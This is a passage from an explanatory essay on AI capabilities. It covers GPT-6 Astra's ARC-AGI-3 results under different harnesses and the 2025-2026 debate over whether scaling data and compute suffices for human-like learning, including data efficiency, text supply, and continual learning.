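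They changed both settings. The model kept its reasoning, and when the history grew too long, it wrote a summary and continued from there, which OpenAI calls compaction. On the public games, its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI trains its models to work this way and uses the same settings in its products.

In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores on the semi-private games, which are not published, and the cost of each complete run, here rounded to the nearest $100:

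| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

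With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness. Much of the difference therefore seems to come from what the model can remember of the game. On the 167 combinations of game and reasoning level that the model solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter, probably because it did not have to work out the same things repeatedly.

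ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare companies because every model then plays under the same conditions. It also thinks a future general intelligence should be able to win with no more help than those conditions provide. The adapter score shows what a model can do with the features it normally uses. The adapter is arguably the better test of whether Astra can learn a new game, because people remember their reasoning from one move to the next, and neither retained reasoning nor compaction is specific to these games. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that critics attributed the record scores to heavy prompt optimisation, but nothing in ARC Prize's description of the adapter fits that.

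On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which is a very large improvement. The headline comparison of 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% is wrong because the two scores come from different harnesses.

A score of 62.7% could come from finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the human baseline, or from matching people on roughly 63% of the levels and failing the rest. The second is probably closer to the truth. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even in games they solved. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

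People still cost less than Astra. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra's cheapest run cost $17,332, so it would have had to cover more than 1,300 games to match that rate, but ARC Prize had planned only hundreds for the whole test.

### What a near-perfect score can show

Much of what Astra did looks like real adaptation. Its notes contained details that it could only have found by playing. In a game about changing the lengths of coloured mechanisms, it invented a shorthand for its plans, such as "extend8 to3". ARC Prize also ran it in a different harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. In the maze game it first wrote a program for finding its way, then added others for combat and for predicting the patrols, and one that checked its predictions against what happened. A store of memorised solutions would not produce this behaviour.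 (The human testers had no such tools, so results from PRO-LONG are not comparable with theirs.)

The sceptical explanation is that developers had trained their models on similar puzzles. They could have done this without a leak of the test games, because the format and 25 of the games are public, and a company could generate many more in the same style. Prior exposure can raise scores a great deal. When Agno, which makes software for AI agents, gave Gemini 3.7 Flash notes that GPT-5.6 had written while playing, the smaller model's score on public games rose from 37% to 96%. Those notes covered the same games used in the test, so the result is better evidence about the public set than about the effect of practice on similar games. Still, it means that only scores on unpublished games are good evidence of learning.

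Both explanations could be true at once. Raventós and colleagues' small networks solved new tasks almost perfectly after training on enough tasks of the same family. If Astra trained on thousands of grid games, it might have acquired a method for learning grid games that would work on any new one but might fail on other kinds of task. Practice would then have produced genuine generalisation, but only among grid games. Practice on some puzzles doesn't always help even with other puzzles. Stojanovski and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model got slightly worse at ARC puzzles after training on other puzzle games.

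Unpublished games rule out memorised solutions fairly well, though the semi-private games do pass through the companies' servers during testing. They cannot rule out practice on similar games. The change of format in March 2026 came closer to controlling for such practice, since developers had had little time to prepare for it, and scores collapsed. But the test harness also discarded the models' reasoning, so nobody can tell how much of the collapse was due to unfamiliarity. The cause of the recovery over the next six months is also unclear, because models were improving generally while developers had a public set of games to practise on.

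Results from games outside the ARC series provide a little evidence of broader ability. According to OpenAI's post, GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. Practice on ARC-style grids could hardly explain that. But it was a single success, reported by a user, and a great deal had been written about the original game. A clean experiment would train the same model with and without ARC-like games and test both versions on unpublished ones. No developer is known to have published such an experiment.

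Even a clean result would not fully measure intelligence as Chollet defined it. Counting actions measures experience within a game but omits prior knowledge, the other part of the definition's denominator. For Astra, that includes everything it learned in training. Chollet tried to control for prior knowledge by using only ideas that everyone has, but a model may also have practiced extensively on similar games, and there is no way to tell how much from the score. So a system can beat people on ARC-AGI-3 without being more intelligent than they are by the 2019 definition.

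*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a related worry that a definition tied so closely to one class of abstract puzzles may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles. The small networks that did well on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest test, support this worry for that test. The worry applies less to Astra's results, because Astra was not built for ARC and also writes software and does mathematics.

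At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on its release as the moment artificial general intelligence arrived. In OpenAI's announcement, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, called the model "a meaningful step change". But ARC Prize wrote that it was not claiming Astra had general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its test games, by contrast, are small and closed, with fixed goals and rules that always work the same way. For its next test, ARC Prize is considering how to measure open-ended innovation and AI systems' ability to improve themselves.

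## 2025 and 2026: whether more data and computing power are enough

By 2026 hardly anyone denied that larger networks and longer training had made AI systems more general. Researchers still disagreed about whether scaling further would be enough to produce a system that learns as widely and as quickly as a person, or whether that would also require something else.

### The case for scale

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes the best-known argument for scale. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that can use ever more computing power work best, by a large margin. He argued that computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers plan as if the amount they have were fixed. If it were, about the only way to improve a program would be to build in what people know about the problem. This helps at first, but such programs eventually stop improving,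 and simpler ones that can use the extra computing power overtake them.

Sutton draws his examples from four fields. In chess, the program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. Go followed a similar pattern 20 years later, though learning from self-play also mattered. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In vision, networks that learn replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

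The pattern has exceptions, such as AlphaFold, which succeeded with some geometry built into its design. The essay is about computing power and does not discuss whether the supply of data will keep up. Sutton expected search and learning to keep scaling, and he wanted AI agents "that can discover like we can", rather than agents that contain what people have already discovered. A language model trained on human text arguably contains much of what people have discovered, so Sutton's later criticism of language models is fairly consistent with the essay.

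In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel presents the AI laboratories' current case and then disputes it. The laboratories train models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of varied settings, and expect the models to develop general problem-solving skills. Patel puts the models' sample efficiency during training at about a millionth of a person's. But a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. A hypothetical $1 billion training run would add one dollar to each of a billion sessions. On this view, a model's ability to learn within a session is what matters, and that ability keeps improving. GPT-6 Astra, which worked out unfamiliar games as it played them, is good evidence of this improvement.

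The argument about cost depends on transfer, meaning that a trained model can handle whatever work its users bring. If each new kind of work needs its own training, the company has to pay for training again each time.

### A child's hundred million words

Children have mastered their native language by the age of 13, after hearing fewer than 100 million words, according to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024). Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, according to *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, updated 2024). At that paper's estimate of 0.8 words per token, this is 12 trillion words, or at least 120,000 times as many as a child hears by that age.

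The usual reply is that the two learners are doing different things. Llama 3 can write computer code and answer questions about law and medicine, which no 13-year-old has learned to do. The child has also spent years looking at things, handling them and talking to people who answered. But sight cannot be essential for language, since blind children learn it largely without difficulty.

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest, removes one of these differences by giving networks no more words than a child hears. In 2024 the limit was 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. The winner, GPT-BERT, learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. BLiMP tests whether a network rates the grammatical sentence in a nearly identical pair as more likely. GPT-BERT scored 86.1% on it with 100 million words, about 2.5 points below people's score, and 81.2% with 10 million.

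The results were much worse on EWoK, a test of basic knowledge about the world. Most entries scored close to the 50% that guessing would give, and GPT-BERT scored highest, at 58.4%. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the training text may not have contained the relevant knowledge. People rarely tell a child that a dropped cup will fall, because the child can see this happen. But adding pictures has not solved the problem so far. No 2024 entry in the category that allowed images beat the organisers' baselines.

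*Baby Scale* (2026) describes a more realistic experiment, with networks trained on transcripts of what individual children heard from 6 to 36 months old. The networks improved acceptably on grammar as the data grew. They improved less on meaning and world knowledge than networks trained on artificial text did. Results also varied a lot from one child's data to another's, so word count alone is a poor measure of what a learner receives.

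Wilcox (2025) concluded from the first BabyLM contest that a network can learn robust generalisations about language from as much text as a child gets, though not yet by means that a child could plausibly use. One of the implausible means was repetition. The best entries in 2024 went through their text many times, and scores rose with the amount of computation. From 2025 the organisers therefore capped the total number of words a network could read, counting repeats, at ten times the word limit for the training text.

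Under those rules, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, considered testing the networks by zero-shot prompting instead of fine-tuning, but decided against it because in-context learning did not emerge reliably from so little data. They cite earlier work in which the internal components it needs developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 20 times the words a child hears. This is a difficulty for anyone who defends scale by pointing to how well models learn within a session, because with current methods models seem to acquire that ability only after training on far more language than a person encounters.

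The contest's 10-million-word category was still far from solved in September 2026. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reported the highest score on the public leaderboard, an average of 42.25 across nine measures. The best entry from another team scored 41.80. Among the ten leading models they list, grammar scores ranged from 67% to 73%, which can't be compared with the 2024 scores because the contest had since capped repetition and made other changes. Scores for everyday physical knowledge ranged from 36 to 41, where guessing gives 37.5. Yang and colleagues say that Qiushi Engine, an AI system they built, carried out the research behind the top-scoring model.

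### Using computing power to save data

If computing power keeps growing much faster than the supply of text, the practical question is how far more computing power can make up for limited text. According to Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the computing power used for pre-training quadruples each year, while web text grows by only 3%. They fixed the data at 200 million tokens and looked for the best model that unlimited computing power could produce from it.

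The ordinary methods failed. Repeating the text too often or enlarging the network too far made predictions on new text worse, because the network fitted accidental details of its training text. The remedy was a much stronger dose of weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero during training. The best setting for the largest networks was about 30 times the usual one. After this change, larger networks always did better, and the loss followed

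L = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of weights in billions. A network with 300 million weights has a predicted loss of 3.60 and one with 1.4 billion has 3.47. However large the network, the loss stays above 3.43.

Kim and colleagues got below that floor by training several networks separately and averaging their predictions. Three networks of 300 million weights each were enough. The networks start from different random weights and see the text in different orders, so each probably picks up somewhat different patterns. The team then trained a single small network to imitate a group of eight, and it kept 83% of the gain. They estimate that the ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much data to match larger groups of larger networks.

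The factor of 5.17 comes from extending fitted curves to infinitely many infinitely large networks, and 200 million tokens is a tiny data set by current standards. But a separate test supports it. A group of networks given further training on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text beat the standard method with 73 billion. These savings are large for a company running out of text, but small compared with a gap of 120,000. They also fit Sutton's argument well, since weight decay and averaging are general methods with no built-in knowledge of language.

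### EfficientZero's two hours of Atari

The largest reductions in data came in games. DQN had needed 200 million frames of each Atari game. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, trained their program, EfficientZero, on 400,000 frames per game. That is about two hours of play, roughly as much practice as the human reference player had. On 26 games, EfficientZero's median human-normalised score was 109.0% and its mean was 194.3%. DQN's median on the same games was about 96%, with 500 times as much data.

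EfficientZero builds on MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to predict how a game will respond and plans with those predictions. Before each move it tries out many sequences of actions in its own model of the game. With only two hours of play, MuZero's model was too inaccurate to be much use, so Ye and colleagues made three changes:

- **Learning from the next screen.** MuZero turns the screen into a list of numbers and predicts what the list will be after an action. It learns to do this only indirectly, from rewards and from its estimates of good moves and positions. EfficientZero also turns the real next screen into a list and trains the prediction to match it. Each frame of play then provides hundreds of numbers to learn from.
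- **Predicting total reward.** In Pong, it is easy to see that a player who stands still will miss the ball, but hard to say on which frame the point will be lost. EfficientZero predicts the sum of the rewards over several steps instead of each one separately.
- **Correcting old recordings.** A program with little data has to reuse play from when it was worse at the game. EfficientZero therefore relies less on what happened in older recordings, and more on a fresh search with its current abilities.

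The last change affects the value that the program learns to assign to a position:

z = u₀ + γu₁ + … + γ^(l−1) u_(l−1) + γ^l v

Here u₀, u₁ and so on are the recorded rewards, γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and v is the fresh search's value for the position l steps later. l is smaller for older recordings.

Ye and colleagues removed each change in turn to see how much it mattered:

| Version | Mean score | Median score |
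|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 194% | 109% |
| Without learning from the next screen | 88% | 34% |
| Without predicting total reward | 148% | 55% |
| Without correcting old recordings | 147% | 84% |
| MuZero | 56% | 23% |

EfficientZero started from random weights, without a human player's years of experience, so its results are strong evidence against the claim that deep learning always needs enormous amounts of data. But it beat the human score on only 14 of the 26 games. On Frostbite, which Lake and colleagues had used to criticise DQN, it scored 296, while the professional averaged 4,335. On Private Eye it scored 97, compared with the professional's 69,571. Ye and colleagues also trained a separate network for each game, so EfficientZero was as narrow as DQN. The results showed that an algorithm could learn some simple games from little play, but not whether the same approach would work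 for a task as broad as language.

### The stock of human text

The supply of text will limit data-hungry methods at some point. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the web pages in Google's index held about 510 trillion tokens in 2024, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much of this text is too poor to be useful, and they thought developers could train on 10% to 40% of it without much loss. But developers can reuse good text, and doing so is worth about as much as having three to five times the amount. If a fifth of the text is usable and repetition makes it worth four times as much, the effective stock is about 400 trillion tokens, which matches their central estimate.

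The largest known training sets held around 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing by a factor of 2.4 each year. At that rate, they would reach 400 trillion tokens in a little over four years. Villalobos and colleagues gave 2028 as the median date and 2026 to 2032 as the likely range. Companies often train a model on more text than is ideal for its size, because smaller models are cheaper to run, and this could bring the date forward by about a year.

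The size of the stock of text is very uncertain, but even four times as much would last only about a year and a half longer if use kept growing at the same rate. Private messages and closed social networks might add a similar amount of time, though using them would seriously violate privacy. Hiring people to write is too slow. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

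Villalobos and colleagues forecast when the text would run out if developers' use of it kept growing at the old rate. They expected developers to find other sources, and did not predict that progress would stop when the text ran out. Leading companies often keep the size of their training data secret, so outsiders cannot check how close these companies are to the limit.

### Text and practice that models produce themselves

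Models can write almost unlimited text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models alone produced 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. That is close to their estimate for all the high-quality text in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. But a model trained repeatedly on model output can lose the rarer parts of human writing, making its text more uniform and less realistic. Mixing in human text reduces the problem.

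Synthetic data works best where a program can check it. AlphaGeometry learned geometry entirely from computer-generated problems, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs little new human text. A shortage of human text is therefore a smaller threat than it seemed in 2022. The limits on this kind of training are the supply of suitable problems and the computing power to attempt them.

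Patel argues that a suitable problem must have a checkable answer and must also be one the model can attempt thousands of times under identical conditions, a property he calls "grindability". A laboratory can give a thousand agents identical copies of a program and ask each to add the same feature, but if it sent a thousand agents to buy the same item on Amazon, Amazon would detect and block them. Patel thinks this is one reason models learned to use ordinary websites and programs more slowly than they learned to code, although success in both is easy to check. Laboratories can build copies of popular websites, but this takes a lot of work.

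For other skills, no copy is possible. Someone who starts a business or fights an election gets one attempt, finds out the result after months or years, and often can't tell which decision was responsible. Patel concludes that a system must be able to learn such skills from little experience. The laboratories instead expect skills learned on repeatable tasks to carry over. The experiments on training with maths and code give this view some support, because skills often transferred to other subjects. But nearly all the tests in those experiments were also short and easy to check, so they are weak evidence about running a business.

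### Why a deployed model does not learn

A model's weights normally stay fixed after release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* gives three main reasons. The first is catastrophic forgetting, which elastic weight consolidation had reduced but not eliminated. Second, if a model learned from every conversation, malicious users could teach it to be racist. Third, even if all users mean well, changing the weights makes the company's pre-release tests a less reliable guide to the model's behavior.

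Developers have several substitutes. They can retrain a model on old and new data together, but this is expensive. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them:

W′ = W + BA

W is a table of the original weights, and B and A are two much thinner tables whose product has the same shape as W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds nearly 17 million weights. With eight columns in B and eight rows in A, B and A together hold only 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Removing them restores the original model exactly. Transformer compares LoRA to a sticky note that can correct a recipe in a cookbook but cannot turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

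The other substitutes change what the model can read. A context window is the amount of text that a model can take into account at once, and by early 2026 several companies offered windows of 1 to 2 million tokens. A model can also save notes in a file or search a database for relevant documents. New employees are often said to need six months before they are of much use, and Patel describes the hope that a window holding six months of work might make changes to the weights unnecessary.

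Such a window is not far off for text alone. An employee who reads, hears and writes 20,000 words on each of 125 working days handles 2.5 million words, or about 3 million tokens. Everything the employee sees would take up far more. The model also has to use a long window well. Amodei told Patel that models may get worse on long inputs if their developers trained them on shorter ones. Patel takes this as a sign that skills learned on short tasks do not carry over well to long ones. It could equally mean that developers need to train on longer inputs, which is a matter of cost.

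Notes can be very effective when they cover the same task, as in Agno's test on ARC's public games. They work well for facts and procedures that someone can write down, and less well for skills like judging which of two plans will fail. They also accumulate with experience, so a model has more to search through. Patel thinks people avoid this problem by compressing what they learn, and that this helps them generalise.

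### The prediction for 2026

In August 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had some evidence that the problem of continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". In late 2025 or early 2026, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that in 2026 "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way".

Google had already published two designs that were steps toward models that keep learning. Titans, from December 2024, adds a small memory network whose weights change during use when something unexpected happens, while the main model stays fixed. Nested Learning, from November 2025, is inspired by the brain. Neither is a widely used model that keeps learning for months.

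The results of 2026 were modest. Cai and colleagues' models still showed catastrophic forgetting. Yang and colleagues had more success with their very small network, which they trained further on harder exercises in using context while penalising changes in its predictions on ordinary text. In two separate runs, the network did better across the nine BabyLM measures than with ordinary further training. They also found that a network could recover its old score on familiar examples and still fail to apply the same skill to new ones. A test that repeats the old questions can therefore miss some of what a network has forgotten.

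No developer is known to have fulfilled Douglas's prediction by early October 2026, although the year was not yet over and companies do not publish everything. "Satisfying" is also vague, so someone who counts long context windows and good notes as continual learning could say the problem is largely solved. A stricter test would compare a model after six months of real work with a fresh copy given the same notes, and check that the model has kept its earlier skills. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI doubts that any special method is necessary and expects further scaling to produce something indistinguishable from the way people learn.

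### What the critics propose

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models have the wrong design. "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," he said before he left Meta in 2025, quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. His alternative, JEPA, predicts a compressed description of what will happen next instead of every word or pixel, leaving out details that don't matter. His company, AMI Labs, wants to use these predictions for planning. A robot controlled by one version, V-JEPA 2, could move objects it had not seen before. EfficientZero's most useful change was based on a similar idea, which is some independent evidence that the idea saves data.

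The article illustrates the problem LeCun wants to solve by comparing the 50 hours of supervised driving its author needed for a licence with the more than 200 million miles driven by Waymo's self-driving cars. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours of driving covers 1,500 miles. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the author had already watched the world for years and Waymo did not need all those miles to reach a beginner's level. LeCun's view would be hard to defend if a scaled-up language model learned physical tasks with as little practice as people need, or if systems like JEPA needed as much data as their rivals.

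Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the ImageNet paper and co-founded OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling. He now thinks it is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He agrees with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle. Large gains from bigger versions of today's methods would be evidence against his view, but they would be hard to identify because companies usually improve their methods while increasing scale.

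Sutton thinks the trouble lies in where the knowledge comes from. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, they call synthetic data "a big mistake". Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent has learned is only an approximation and needs constant updating. A chess simulator can be perfect, which may be why self-play worked so well in chess, but nobody has a perfect simulator of a business.

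Sutton estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. He also says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, a method that regularly resets a few little-used parts of a network. The method mainly addresses a related problem, in which a network gradually loses its ability to learn anything new after long training. Researchers could test his claim by training a large language model on a long series of tasks with this method and then checking its performance on the earliest ones. The broader view would be wrong if a model with fixed weights could keep up with a changing world for years by reading and taking notes.

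Patel accepts that present methods will keep producing better models. He objects that the most useful information appears only after release, when a model makes mistakes in real organisations, and that the laboratories discard it. He wants models to learn from this experience and store the results in their weights. He would be wrong if training on repeatable tasks produced a model that could learn to run a company or win a court case within a single long session.

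In 2018, Gary Marcus proposed combining neural networks with systems that manipulate explicit symbols. Models that write and run programs partly do this, so their success can be taken as support for his view. The olympiad proofs of 2025 are harder to reconcile with it, because the models used no formal proof system. A network that reasoned reliably on unfamiliar problems without any symbolic tools would be stronger evidence against him.

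Amodei is the most optimistic of the six about existing methods. In 2023 he already saw only a 10% chance that a lack of data would stop progress. His view of continual learning would look wrong if models trained on very long inputs still failed to improve over months of work.

### What researchers expected in 2025

In a survey for its report on the future of the field, AAAI (2025), a scientific society for AI researchers, asked how likely it was that scaling up current AI approaches would lead to artificial general intelligence. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 76% of respondents answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked at universities and 19% at companies.

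The Decoder's headline *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* is misleading, because the question covered all current approaches to AI, not only language models. The report, written by 24 researchers, does identify specific weaknesses in existing systems, including long-term planning, continual learning and memory for particular events.

The answers are hard to interpret. Researchers could have answered "unlikely" whether they expected scaling to need one modest new idea or thought the whole approach was a dead end. University researchers may know less about unpublished results than those at the leading companies, but they have less money at stake. The report appeared in March 2025, before the gold-medal results at the mathematical olympiad and before any model had learned to play ARC's new games, so the survey does not measure how many researchers have since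 changed their minds.
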